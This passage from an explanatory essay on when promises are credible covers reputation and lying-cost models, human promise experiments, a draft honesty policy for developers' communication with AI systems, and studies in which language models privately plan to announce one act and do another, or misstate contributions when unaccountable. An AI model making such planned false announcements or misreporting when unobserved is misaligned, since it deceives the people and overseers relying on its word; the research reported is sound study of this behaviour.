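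Observers can also see a breach where there was none. Suppose a good product is worth 100 and costs 50 to make, but one in ten breaks even when the seller is honest, so buyers pay 90. If buyers never forgave a breakdown, every honest seller would eventually go out of business. In Cabral's model, they can instead boycott the seller for a fixed time. With δ at 0.9, the boycott must last at least two periods to deter cheating. With a two-period boycott, an honest seller's business is worth about 342, compared with 211 if the boycott were permanent. Honest sellers still suffer undeserved boycotts, because sellers would cheat if buyers overlooked every breakdown.

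If the stakes are large enough, reputation won't keep a speaker honest even when everyone is watching. In the example above, a speaker who is certain to be caught loses 180, so she breaks any promise if doing so gains her more than 180. A long record of keeping small promises is therefore weak evidence that she will keep a big one, and she may even have built that record in order to break the big one. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models people who become credible by being consistently reliable, and works out when they benefit from betraying the trust they have earned.

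A known end to the relationship causes a different problem. Suppose everyone knows the farmer will retire after her tenth harvest. In the tenth season she has no future help to lose, so she won't pay, and a neighbour who realises this won't rely on her promise. In the ninth season, her only reason to pay would be to protect her credibility in the tenth, but she will have none then whatever she does. So she won't pay in the ninth season either. The same reasoning applies to the eighth, and so on back to the first. If nobody knows which season will be the last, the argument has no starting point, and the chance that there will be no next season only lowers δ.

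### Why a small doubt can restore honesty

The economist Reinhard Selten made this argument about a chain store that faces possible competitors in one town after another. The store would like a reputation for starting price wars, but a price war costs it more than sharing the market. It won't fight in the last town, so by the same backward reasoning it won't fight anywhere. Selten called this a paradox because one would expect the store to fight early to scare off later competitors.

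*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) adds a small chance that the store enjoys fighting. A store that doesn't enjoy it then has a reason to pretend it does, because a single peaceful response would reveal the truth. In the paper's example, a chance of one in a thousand keeps competitors out as long as more than ten towns remain.

The same reasoning also applies to promises. Suppose the farmer has two seasons left, with a different neighbour in each, and the second neighbour will know whether she paid the first. Both think there is a 30 per cent chance she is an honest type who always pays. Each will help only if he thinks payment is at least 50 per cent likely. Help is worth 100 to her and wages cost 30, and this time she gets no help unless she makes a promise that her neighbour believes.

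If she is dishonest, she won't pay in the last season. In the season before, neither of the obvious policies works:

- If dishonest farmers always refused, paying would prove that she was honest. The second neighbour would then help her, so she would do better to spend 30 now and gain 100 later.
- If dishonest farmers always paid, paying would prove nothing. The second neighbour would still think her only 30 per cent likely to be honest and would stay at home, so she would have spent 30 for nothing.

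In equilibrium, a dishonest farmer pays the first neighbour with probability 3/7. Honest farmers who pay and dishonest farmers who pay then each make up 30 per cent of all farmers, so the second neighbour is indifferent between helping and refusing a farmer who has paid. He helps 30 per cent of the time, which makes a dishonest farmer's expected future gain from paying equal to the 30 it costs her. The first neighbour has a 60 per cent chance of getting his wages, so he helps even though he thinks the farmer is probably dishonest.

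The required chance of honesty falls as the number of remaining seasons grows, from one in two with one season left to one in four with two and less than one in a thousand with ten. When many seasons remain, a dishonest farmer pays every time, because one refusal would lose her all the later help. She starts to risk refusing only near the end. CDT recommends all of this, because each payment causes the next neighbour to keep trusting her. Her early promises are sincere, since she plans to keep them.

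In *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, Milgrom and Roberts (1982) independently reached a similar result. They trace Selten's paradox to the assumption that what is best for the store is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Under that assumption, competitors would still expect a peaceful response after watching the store fight every earlier rival. The assumption looks very fragile. Kreps and Wilson report Milgrom's observation that reputation can survive even if every competitor knows that the store dislikes fighting, provided they aren't sure that the others know it too.

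So the unravelling argument is probably a poor guide to how people with a shared history will behave. But reputation solves the problem only because hearers think the speaker might be an honest person, which she is not. If it were common knowledge that the farmer was a CDT agent who cared only about work and money, hearers would see no chance that she was honest and would have no reason to believe her promises, even in the first season.

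### Honest enough to be believed

A reputation for honesty can be worth more than a reputation for always doing the same thing. In one example from Fudenberg and colleagues, high quality is cheap to produce in some periods and expensive in others. If the two are equally common, a firm known for always producing high quality earns 1 in cheap periods and loses 1 in expensive ones, for an average of 0. A firm known for keeping its word can promise high quality when it is cheap and admit to low quality when it isn't. Customers stay away in the expensive periods, so the firm earns 0 in those and averages 0.5 overall.

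However, a promise of high quality may make customers trust a firm less. If they think dishonest firms are the most likely to make that promise, an honest firm may do best to announce low quality and deliver it. Customers then never buy, and never find out that they were wrong. Fudenberg and colleagues show that a patient firm can avoid this outcome if it is occasionally able to supply only one level of quality, as when a contractor falls ill. An honest firm that can supply only high quality has to promise it, so the promise can't be strong evidence of dishonesty. Each time a firm keeps a promise that customers doubted, its next promise becomes more credible.

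The published version, *A reputation for honesty* (2022), extends this to promises that a firm means to keep but can't. In 1992 the manufacturer Lincoln Electric promised workers a share of its domestic profits, but losses abroad then wiped out the surplus. Reputation can still keep a firm honest in such cases if the firm usually knows in advance what it will be able to do.

A patient speaker may still lie. Pei (2020), in *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, studies an adviser who wants every client to buy, whether or not the product is good. Clients see how earlier recommendations turned out, but they don't know how much the adviser dislikes lying. Suppose the product is good 30 per cent of the time and a client buys only if it is at least 50 per cent likely to be good. An adviser who never lied would make a sale 30 per cent of the time. If clients think the adviser might dislike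 lying as much as losing 90 per cent of a sale's value, a very patient adviser who doesn't mind lying can make sales up to about 58 per cent of the time. The adviser profits from clients' trust by lying, then tells the truth often enough to rebuild it.

### When lying itself is costly

Reputation is one source of what economists call a lying cost. Others include fines, the effort of falsifying accounts, and a dislike of lying itself. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2008) adds such a cost to Crawford and Sobel's model. In that model, Sally wanted a job 0.1 more demanding than the company would choose for her, and she could credibly make only vague claims.

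Now suppose that overstating her ability by d lowers her payoff by d². The company corrects for her exaggeration and gives her the job that suits her ability, which is 0.1 short of the job she wants. Claiming slightly more would bring her closer to that job, but each further step loses her more than the last, and beyond d = 0.1 the added loss outweighs the gain. So over most of the range she exaggerates by about 0.1 and the company subtracts 0.1. Doubling the loss from lying would halve the exaggeration.

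She can't claim an ability above 1. If her ability is higher than about 0.86, she claims exactly 1, and the company sets the job's demands at 0.93. Kartik shows that however costly lying is, some speakers with different abilities all make this top claim. As the cost approaches zero, nearly all speakers make it, and claims become greatly inflated.

The cost of lying makes Sally's statements much more informative to the company, even though almost all of them in this model are false. Sally benefits too, since her average loss, including that cost, falls from about 0.04 to about 0.02. She would gain nothing by becoming truthful on her own, because the company would still subtract 0.1.

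Eilat and Neeman (2023), in *Communication with endogenous deception costs*, think the cost of a lie should depend on what the hearer comes to believe. A patient who leaves the dentist's office saying she has just had the best time of her life has lied, but nobody believes her, so they would assign her lie no cost. In their model, the cost grows with the distance between the belief a message produces and the belief the hearer should have had in that situation.

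Their example has two possible states, one of which has a probability of one-third. The sender gains 1 if the receiver acts, and he will act only if he thinks this state is at least 50 per cent likely. If deception costs her nothing, he ignores her and she gains nothing. If its cost equals the change in his belief, she can credibly tell him the truth, because falsely convincing him that the state holds would move his belief from 0 to 1 and cost her the 1 she gained. He then acts one-third of the time.

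If a farmer's neighbour ignores what she says, Kartik's lying cost still gives her a reason not to say "I will pay" when it is false, but Eilat and Neeman's does not, because the lie doesn't change what he believes. Which cost is more realistic depends on where it comes from. An auditor punishes a false figure whether or not anyone relied on it, but a person presumably feels guilty about misleading a friend only if the friend was misled.

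### Speaking falsely and breaking one's word

The farmer may suffer for speaking falsely on the first day or for breaking her word on the next. Her promise raises the chance of help from 0.2 to 0.7, help is worth 100, and paying costs 30.

| Cost to the farmer | What she says | What she does if he helps | Expected value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "I will pay" | Refuses | 70 |
| 40 for speaking falsely | "I will pay" | Refuses | 30 |
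| 60 for speaking falsely | Nothing | Owes nothing | 20 |
| 20 for breaking her word | "I will pay" | Refuses | 56 |
| 40 for breaking her word | "I will pay" | Pays | 49 |

A penalty for speaking falsely affects only what she says. She has already incurred it by the next morning, when she decides whether to pay her neighbour, and paying won't undo it. If the penalty is above 50, she says nothing and probably gets no help. A penalty for breaking her word affects whether she pays. Once it exceeds 30 she does, so her promise is true when she makes it. Here a penalty of 40 for breaking the promise leaves them both better off than a penalty of 60 for making a false one.

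A penalty for false promises can also make other people's promises credible. If it deters every farmer who plans not to pay from promising, neighbours can believe those who still promise. But the penalty has to be higher to do this. A neighbour who fully believed a promise would be certain to help, so a false promise would be worth 100 before the penalty, and silence would be better only if the penalty were above 80.

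In *Promises and Endogenous Reneging Costs*, Heller and Sturrock (2020) study two partners who each promise a level of effort and then choose how hard to work. Each suffers more the further their effort is from what they promised. Both gain if both work hard, but each wants to do slightly less than the other. If they suffer little from breaking promises, their promises have no effect and neither works.

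The same happens if they are strongly averse to breaking their word. A partner who will almost certainly do what he promised won't work harder in response to a more generous promise, so neither has a reason to make one, and each tries to promise less than the other. If their aversion is moderate, they promise high effort and deliver some of it. This result holds only when both partners make promises and effort is more productive when the other person works hard too, so it doesn't apply to the farmer, whose neighbour works before she decides whether to pay.

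How strongly people actually feel such costs when nobody can punish them is a matter for experiments.

### Promises to AI systems

A speaker with a poor reputation can try to rebuild the conditions under which people would believe it. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), for example, is a sample policy for companies that may want to make deals with the AI systems they develop. It starts from the premise that an AI system currently has little reason to believe a developer's offer. Developers routinely lie to their systems in tests, they control most of what the systems see, and no law forbids defrauding an AI. In terms of the condition above, developers often gain from deception, and q is low.

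The draft reserves a pair of markers, called honesty tags, for statements that need unusual trust. The company promises not to intentionally deceive its systems in anything it puts between the tags. However, the text used for initial training may contain false tagged statements, and the company may test some systems with such statements if it has trained those systems to expect this. Filters stop outsiders from using the tags. The company can therefore keep using fictional scenarios in ordinary tests without destroying the credibility of tagged statements. The draft also bars the company from making insincere offers of cooperation to systems that don't know about the policy, with a similar exception for testing.

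Several provisions would raise q. The company logs every authorised use of the tags, a compliance officer reviews the log and publishes a report each quarter, and whistleblowers are protected. In one variant, the company also signs a contract to pay penalties for violations, which would add a direct cost of lying. Under the draft, the company intends to compensate systems harmed by deception and would keep the data needed to do so, but it makes no firm commitment to pay.

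The obvious weakness is that a system learns about the company's past conduct largely from data the company selected, so a dishonest company could hide its violations, like the seller who erases records. The draft forbids removing examples of violations from the training data, but this is another promise from the same company. Forethought hopes that advanced systems will be able to tell real public discussion of the policy from fabricated discussion. Enforceable penalties would probably help more, because employees or auditors could expose a breach that no AI system had noticed, but the system would still have to believe that the contract existed.

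### The last harvest

Reputation can make the farmer's promise true by changing what she will do later. If enough future help depends on paying, she will pay, and her neighbour has reason to believe her when she says "I will pay." This requires no change to CDT. But she still won't pay when the future loss is too small, and in her last season, if everyone knows what she cares about, there is no future loss.

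She herself is worse off for this, since being believed and paying is worth 29 more to her than being ignored. CDT would therefore recommend giving up as much as 29 beforehand for an arrangement that made her pay, such as leaving the wages with a third party. Without such an arrangement, it recommends refusing to pay once the work is done. The stranger in Derek Parfit's example, who will die in the desert unless a driver believes his promise of payment, is in the same position but has far more to lose.

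Hume thought that people first kept promises out of self-interest, and later also out of a moral sentiment. For a CDT agent, that sentiment would count against breaking its word even if no one found out. A farmer who felt it strongly enough would pay even after her last harvest, and a neighbour who knew this about her could safely help. CDT would recommend paying if she felt this way, but it can't give her the feeling.

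## What do people and language models do when they can promise one thing and plan another?

The farmer loses nothing by making a false promise unless someone punishes her or she minds making it. Experiments can measure how many people mind, and so whether false promises have a downside for the speaker in practice. They can also show how often words and plans differ, provided the experimenter can find out the plan. They can't show what it is rational to say. If most people keep promises to strangers that they would gain by breaking, a defender of CDT can treat them as caring about their word, and if most people break such promises, they may still be making a mistake.

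### Printed promises and personal ones

Charness and Dufwenberg (2008), in *Broken Promises*, studied a game much like the farmer's. Player A can stay out, which gives both players $5, or go in. If A goes in, player B can take $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die. If B rolls, B gets $10 whatever the result, and A gets $12 unless the die shows a one, which leaves A with nothing. Rolling therefore costs B $4 and gives A $10 on average. The players were anonymous and met only once. The experimenters rolled a die for every B, whatever B had chosen, so nobody in the room could tell who had refused.

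If B cares only about money, B will take the $14, and will say beforehand whatever is most likely to get A to take part. In one treatment, B could not send a message. In another, B sent A either a sheet reading "I promise to choose Roll" or a blank one. In the third, B could write any message.

| | No messages | Printed promise or blank sheet | Own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A went in | 25 of 45 | 25 of 48 | 31 of 42 |
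| B rolled | 20 of 45 | 28 of 48 | 28 of 42 |
| B promised to roll | – | 41 of 48 | 24 of 42 |
| A went in after a promise | – | 23 of 41 | 22 of 24 |
| B rolled after promising | – | 25 of 41 | 18 of 24 |

Even without messages, 44 per cent of the Bs rolled, giving up $4 to help a stranger. The printed promise did not make As more likely to go in, but nearly all the As who received a promise in the sender's own words did so. Going in earns A an average of $10 times the chance that B rolls, so it beats the $5 from staying out if that chance is above 50 per cent. As who had received a printed promise guessed, on average, that 50 per cent of Bs had rolled, while those who had received a personal one guessed 66 per cent. Since 61 per cent of the Bs who sent the printed promise did roll, the As who stayed out after receiving it were a little too suspicious.

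It is less clear that personal promises made the Bs more trustworthy. The difference between 61 and 75 per cent is not statistically significant in groups this small. The Bs who wrote their own messages also had to think of promising for themselves, and those who did may have been more inclined to roll anyway. The written instructions for the printed promise also stated that it was not binding. The instructions for free-form messages, which came from the pair's earlier study, lacked this statement, although the experimenters usually made this clear when people asked.

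### Guilt or a dislike of lying?

Charness and Dufwenberg considered two explanations for why people keep such a promise. Under *lying aversion*, breaking a promise is as bad for B as losing a fixed k dollars, whatever A believed, so B rolls if k is more than the $4 B would gain by refusing. Under *guilt aversion*, B dislikes letting A down. If B thinks A puts the chance of a roll at t, B thinks A expects 10t dollars. The guilt from refusing is then as bad for B as losing g × 10t dollars, where g measures how sensitive B is to guilt. If g is 0.6, B rolls when t is above two-thirds.

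The two accounts resemble the two kinds of lying cost in Kartik's model and in Eilat and Neeman's. They differ on when a promise changes what the speaker will do. A lie-averse B who promises has a new reason to roll even if A doesn't believe the promise. A guilt-averse B has that reason only if B expects A to believe it. A promise that A believes can then be self-fulfilling, because it raises t. Guilt can also lead B to roll without having promised anything, if A is counting on a roll.

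To compare the explanations, Charness and Dufwenberg asked each B to guess what share of Bs the As who went in had expected to roll, and paid for accurate guesses. When people wrote their own messages, the Bs who rolled guessed 73 per cent on average and those who refused guessed 45. With printed promises the averages were 59 and 51, a much weaker relationship. These results fit guilt aversion, but the decision may instead produce the belief, because someone who has decided to roll may assume that everybody expects it. Ellingsen and colleagues, whose own experiments found no significant link between beliefs and acts, explained the pattern this way.

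A better test would raise A's expectations without a promise from B. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, did this by switching partners. Pairs exchanged messages before learning which of them would decide how to divide some money. Some deciders then got a new partner, who might have received a promise from somebody else. If people kept promises only to avoid guilt about disappointing expectations, a decider would treat that partner as well as someone he had made a promise to. The deciders realised that these partners expected more than partners who had received no promise, but did not treat them any better. Vanberg concluded that people prefer to keep their own promises.

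Charness and Dufwenberg replied that both motives probably matter, since beliefs and acts were still strongly related in Vanberg's data as a whole. In *Promises and partner-switch*, Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa (2023) argue that Vanberg tested informal agreements rather than one-sided promises, since both people could send messages. The farmer's case is between the two, because her promise is an offer that her neighbour accepts by going to work.

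Krupka, Leider and Jiang found in *Renegotiation Behavior and Promise-keeping Norms* that most people in another trust-based game made promises and largely kept them, even at a cost. Having the opportunity to renegotiate made people more trustworthy, though many never used it.

### People who would rather say nothing

Someone who dislikes breaking promises can also avoid it by not making them. In *Cheap Talk Is Not Cheap*, Kirchsteiger, Legros and Aghadadashli (2021) found that many of their 200 participants did this. The participants played 15 rounds, changing partners each time. In every round, each player had an equal chance of getting cooperative or uncooperative payoffs, and only that player knew which.

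| Player's payoff | Partner chooses High | Partner chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative player chooses High | 50 | 10 |
| Cooperative player chooses Low | 24 | 20 |
| Uncooperative player chooses High | 22 | 10 |
| Uncooperative player chooses Low | 24 | 20 |

An uncooperative player does best by choosing Low whatever the partner does, but gains 4 if the partner chooses High. Before choosing, each player could send the message "I will play H" or nothing. If players cared only about money, the uncooperative ones would send the message as often as the cooperative ones, so it would carry no information.

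Cooperative players sent the message 82 per cent of the time and uncooperative players only 43 per cent, so the message was some evidence that its sender was cooperative. Cooperative players chose High 97 per cent of the time when both sides had sent it, and 32 per cent of the time when neither had. They earned 30.8 on average, compared with 21.7 in sessions without messages and a maximum average of 30 in any equilibrium of the standard theory.

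This looks like strong evidence that many people won't make a promise they mean to break, but the players had little to gain from lying. Going by how partners responded, sending the message raised an uncooperative player's expected earnings by about 1.2 units, or 5 euro cents. People who won't lie for five cents might well lie for more. Cooperative players had good reason to send the message and still kept quiet 18 per cent of the time, so scruples probably don't fully explain why uncooperative players kept quiet.

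In some sessions, sending the message cost 3 units. Uncooperative players then almost never sent it (4 per cent), but only 49 per cent of cooperative players did. The free message was more useful, even though more people abused it. When two cooperative players met, both chose High 81 per cent of the time if the message was free, compared with 63 per cent if they had to pay for it.

Kirchsteiger and colleagues explain this with a model in which half the players always keep their promises. An uncooperative player who always keeps promises says nothing, because after promising High they would have to choose it and would lose by that choice.

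In Charness's prisoner's dilemma, most senders said they would cooperate, but few of them did. Guilt aversion is one possible explanation, because senders who don't expect to be believed don't expect to let anyone down by defecting.

### Asking a language model for its plan

The researchers in these experiments had to infer what people were planning when they spoke. With a language model, researchers can ask for a written plan before the model speaks. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Agents Lie* with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Newer models have since replaced all three, and the results apply only to the ones tested.

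Five players, either copies of one model or a mixture of models, played each game for ten rounds. In each round, every player first wrote a private plan of what it would do and what it would announce. The players then made public announcements one after another, and each chose an act in private. Afterwards each player saw everyone's announcements, acts and payoffs and gave the others trust scores from 1 to 5, which went into its own prompt for the next round. There were 126 conditions, 18 with a single model and 108 with mixtures, and 20 trials of each produced about 126,000 sets of plan, announcement and act.

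The six games were:

- **Diner's dilemma.** Five diners split the bill and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish. The expensive dish leaves a diner $3.80 better off whatever the others order, but everyone gets $3 if all order cheap and $2 if all order expensive.
- **El Farol bar.** Going out is worth $10 if fewer than half of the players go and costs $5 otherwise. Staying at home is worth nothing.
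- **Tragedy of the commons.** Each player catches up to five fish, and everyone gets nothing if the total is more than 15.
- **Volunteer's dilemma.** A volunteer gets nothing, and the others get $1 each if somebody volunteers. If nobody does, everyone loses $5.
- **Public goods.** Each player starts with five tokens and can put any number into a pool, which grows by half before the players share it equally.
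- **Weakest link.** Each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5, and receives $3 for each unit of the lowest effort in the group minus $2 for each unit of its own.

The table gives the percentage of announcements that each model broke when it played with copies of itself.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 96.7 | 26.7 | 98.4 |
| El Farol bar | 49.3 | 36.6 | 98.6 |
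| Tragedy of the commons | 74.2 | 53.8 | 10.1 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 29.2 | 61.9 | 65.7 |
| Public goods | 25.5 | 19.8 | 87.6 |
| Weakest link | 15.3 | 0.0 | 25.0 |

So no model had a fixed level of honesty. The variation was large, though not quite as large as the paper's summary suggests. The summary gives a range of 0 to 98.6 per cent "for the same model", but those figures come from different models, Claude (0) and Llama (98.6).

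The theory of cheap talk would predict some of this pattern. In the weakest link game, a player gains nothing by getting the others to work harder than it does, much as Susan gains nothing by sending Roberto to the wrong restaurant. GPT-5.2 and Claude both broke the fewest announcements in this game, and the Claude players all chose full effort in every round. In the diner's dilemma, each diner who switches to the cheap dish saves the speaker $1.20, so a speaker who cares only about money should announce "cheap" if that might persuade anyone, and then order the expensive dish. The GPT-5.2 players did this but persuaded nobody. They all ordered the expensive dish in every round and got $2 each.

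The models were also told to maximise their own payoffs, which is the farmer's goal. A model's broken announcements therefore show how it behaves when given that goal. It might behave differently if it were given no goal.

### Which breaches were planned?

Three conditions had the most breaches: GPT-5.2 and Llama in the diner's dilemma, and Llama in the El Farol game. In all three, almost every breach followed a private plan to announce one act and do another. These announcements are the closest the experiment comes to false promises, although an announcement doesn't give anyone a right to have the act carried out.

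Elsewhere the models often broke announcements that had matched their plans. In the volunteer's dilemma, GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5 per cent of its breaches. A player that has offered to volunteer may then hear another player offer, and it gains $1 by leaving the job to that player. Its announcement was sincere at the time, like the promise of the farmer who changes her mind overnight. When several players reason this way, nobody volunteers. All three models averaged payoffs below zero, though each player could have got zero by volunteering every time.

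Conversely, in 22 per cent of cases in the El Farol game, Claude planned to do something other than what it would announce, but then did what it had announced.

A written plan is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Shi and colleagues point out, the model generates it as text that may not reflect the process that produces the act. The prompts also probably inflated the match between plan and act. They had separate questions about what the model would do and what it would say, which hints that the answers may differ, and they repeated the model's plan before it made its announcement and before it acted.

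A broken announcement doesn't always hurt anyone, either. In the diner's dilemma, the Llama players announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one. They broke as many announcements as the GPT-5.2 players, but got $2.99 each. In the El Farol game, almost all of them announced that they would go to the bar and then stayed at home, so nobody was misled into a loss and almost nobody collected the $10. Neither pattern looks strategic. A diner who cares only about money has no reason to order the cheap dish, or to announce the expensive one before ordering it.

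### What ten rounds of reputation changed

The players could see who had kept their word. The prompts didn't give the number of rounds, so the unravelling argument didn't apply. Breaches became rarer in many of the games, but this could be interpreted in two ways.

In the diner's dilemma, the Claude players broke every announcement in the first round, 6 per cent in the second, and 12 to 28 per cent in later rounds. Their payoffs stayed at $2, so they were still ordering the expensive dish, but they had mostly stopped announcing the cheap one. Their average trust in one another rose from 1.0 to 2.9, though none of them was better off.

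In the public goods game, the average payoff is 5 plus half the average contribution, so we can calculate the average contribution from the payoff. GPT-5.2's breach rate fell from 97 per cent in the first round to 5 per cent in the last, while its average contribution ended close to zero. Claude's breach rate fell from 100 to 8 per cent, but its average contribution rose from zero to about two of the five tokens. Larger contributions made the players' statements more accurate only in Claude's case.

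Like penalties for speaking falsely and for breaking one's word, a bad record can lead a speaker either to admit what it is going to do or to do something better. A falling rate of broken announcements doesn't show which has happened.

Models sometimes kept breaking their announcements despite a bad record. GPT-5.2 and Llama still broke at least 90 per cent of theirs in every round of the diner's dilemma, and in the volunteer's dilemma GPT-5.2's rate rose from 10 to 33 per cent. Every condition included the trust scores, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reputation from the effect of seeing how earlier rounds turned out.

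Mixing the models produced large differences in payoff. A single Llama player announcing first among four Claude players in the diner's dilemma averaged $0.02, while the Claude players averaged $2.62, which implies that Llama ordered the cheap dish about half the time. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treated announcements as commitments while the others treated them as cheap talk, but their own figures make this doubtful. In all-Llama groups, players ordered the cheap dish even when the others had announced the expensive one, and in this mixture Claude's acts matched Llama's announcements more often (80 per cent) than Llama's matched Claude's (55 per cent). Hearing everyone else's announcements first didn't help Llama, which did slightly worse when it announced last.

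### Announcements the model did not choose

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, assigned the announcements instead of letting the models choose them. The researchers told a model which act it had publicly announced and what the other players had announced, then asked what it would do. They used the same six games, played once, and covered every possible combination of announcements. The nine models, all since superseded, included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

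On average, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6 per cent of scenarios, ranging from 29 per cent for the smaller of two Qwen models to 68 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. When a model could gain by a breach without harming the group, it made such a breach 73 per cent of the time. When it could gain by a breach that harmed the group, whether or not that was its only way to gain, it did so 38 per cent of the time.

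Assigning the announcements gives every model the same opportunities, which makes the models easier to compare. But it also means that these breaches can't be false promises, because the model didn't choose the words and had no plan when it "spoke". Some of the announcements were ones that no sensible player would make, so departing from them is not much of a fault.

The companion study seems to contradict the finding that breaches are planned. A second model, GPT-5.1, rated the explanations given for 20,428 breaches. For most models, the majority of explanations showed little or no sign that the model had noticed it was departing from an announcement. The difference may come from the prompts, since models in the companion study gave an act and some brief reasoning, while those in the other study gave a plan and an announcement side by side. Brief reasoning that doesn't mention the announcement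 doesn't show whether the model took it into account.

### Two later studies

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, let models talk freely during a public goods game and compared what they said they would contribute with what they gave. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 3, were already old when accessed in June 2026. When nobody could punish, players gave something in 59 per cent of choices without public messages and 92 per cent with them. Claude's average contribution rose from 10 of its 20 tokens to all 20. Each token returned only 0.32 to the player who gave it, so a player who cared only about its payoff in that round would have given nothing.

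In other versions an elected manager could punish players. When everyone could see the punishments, Claude, GPT-4o and Grok never misstated their contributions by more than the study's margin. When players could not tell who had punished them, the three models did so 2.0, 2.4 and 4.3 per cent of the time. Alibaba's Qwen Plus did so about 21 per cent of the time in both cases. Seyedin and colleagues take this as evidence that accountability keeps most models honest, but they ran only five trials of each setup and warn against relying on differences of a few points. The manager could see every contribution in all versions, and only what players learned about punishments varied, so the study doesn't test what models do when a breach is likely to go unnoticed.

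In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested the newest models in any of these studies. They ran Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3 between August and October 2026. Newer versions of some of these are already out. The researchers told two copies of a model how the last round of a prisoner's dilemma had gone. Each copy decided whether to apologise, saw the other's decision, and then chose whether to cooperate. An apology promises nothing explicitly, but it is as easy to make as a promise and suggests better conduct to come.

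After defecting against a partner that had cooperated, GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always apologised, and then cooperated 96 and 99 per cent of the time respectively. Claude cooperated 73 per cent of the time when it had apologised and 41 per cent when it hadn't. Mistral cooperated after only 48 per cent of its apologies. Mistral also apologised every time its partner had defected and it had done nothing wrong, and then cooperated about 20 per cent of the time. The reasons models gave predicted cooperation no better than their apologies did. When the defecting player said its reason was to repair trust, both players cooperated next in about 74 per cent of Claude's games and 23 per cent of Mistral's.

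The models chose when to apologise, so these figures don't show that apologising caused anything. They do show that a non-binding apology can predict one model's next act well and another's poorly. Partners didn't always cooperate in return, even with the reliable apologisers. They cooperated 66 per cent of the time after GPT-5.5 apologised for defecting, and 46 per cent of the time after Gemini did. A partner that defected didn't necessarily doubt the apology, since defecting gives a higher payoff in a single prisoner's dilemma whatever the other player does.

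## What if the hearer can tell what the speaker will do?

A false promise fails if hearers distrust the speaker's incentives or know her record. It also fails if the hearer can see that she won't keep it. Such a hearer is a predictor, someone who responds to a forecast of what the speaker will do, whatever she says. The best-known example involves a man stranded in a desert.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

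Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver, a stranger, and offers her a great reward for taking him home. He can't pay her there, so he promises to pay when they arrive.

His offer fails because he is transparent and "never self-denying". A transparent person can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. Someone who is never self-denying never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows that he won't pay. The driver can tell, and she leaves him in the desert for the night. If he had been disposed to keep his promises even when that was worse for him, she would have taken him home. Parfit argues that he can't solve the problem by deciding to pay, because he can't decide to do what he knows he won't do.

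Parfit was discussing the self-interest theory, on which each person's ultimate rational aim is that his own life go as well as possible. The example also applies to CDT, even if the agent isn't selfish. A CDT agent who wanted only to feed the hungry would also keep the reward after getting home, if it thought the money would do more good spent on food.

The stakes are higher in later versions. In Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the man will die of thirst without a ride, and the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who has spent his life studying fleeting facial expressions. Ekman wants $1,000 from a cash machine in town and doesn't want the bother of suing for it, so he asks whether the man can honestly say he will pay. He also asks whether the man has thought it through, and whether he is trying to think one thing now while knowing he will think another in town. These questions rule out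 the obvious strategy of not thinking about the town until one gets there.

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give the driver a 99 per cent success rate at detecting lies and treat death as equivalent to losing $1,000,000.

### In town and in the desert

Suppose that rescue is worth 100 to the hitchhiker and the fare is 10. Once he is in town, he ends up with 90 if he pays and 100 if he refuses. Refusing can't put him back in the desert, so CDT recommends it. EDT does too, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out. He already knows that he is safe, so paying would give him no further evidence of his rescue and would leave him 10 poorer.

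Back in the desert, he can foresee all this, and his only choice is what to say. Suppose the driver ignores his words and judges him by his face, which she reads correctly 90 per cent of the time. The table gives his expected value.

| | Says "I will pay" | Says "I won't pay" |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay in town | 81 | 81 |
| Would refuse in town | 10 | 10 |

If someone would refuse, there is a 10 per cent chance that the driver misreads him, whatever he says. CDT is therefore indifferent between the two sentences, as it was when the farmer's neighbour ignored what she said. He loses the 71 that separates the rows because he is going to refuse and the driver can probably tell, and he would lose just as much if he admitted it.

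The words matter a little more if the driver is a lie detector who asks a question, because she presumably won't take anyone who answers "no". For a hitchhiker who would refuse to pay, "no" is then worth 0 and "yes" is still worth 10, so CDT recommends the false promise. With Yudkowsky and Soares's figures, the lie is worth 1 per cent of $1,000,000, or $10,000. A hitchhiker who would pay also says "yes" but can expect $989,010, so the choice of words can't explain the difference.

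### How good a reader does the driver have to be?

Let p be the chance that the driver reads a hitchhiker correctly, and suppose that it is the same for those who would pay and those who wouldn't. A payer gets a ride if she reads him correctly, so he expects 90p. A non-payer gets one only if she misreads him, so he expects 100(1 − p). Payers do better if

90p > 100(1 − p)

which means that p must be above 100/190, or about 0.53. The driver hardly has to beat a coin toss.

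With a fare of 50, payers expect only 50p, so p must be above two-thirds for them to do better than non-payers. In general, if the fare is a fraction f of the value of the rescue, the threshold is 1/(2 − f). It is close to one-half when the fare is trivial and approaches 1 as the fare approaches the rescue's full value. The farmer pays 30 for help worth 100, so farmers who pay do better than farmers who don't only if the neighbour reads them correctly more than about 59 per cent of the time. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the threshold is about 50.03 per cent.

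A defender of CDT can accept all of these calculations. They compare two kinds of people, but the man in town isn't choosing which kind he was when the driver looked at him.

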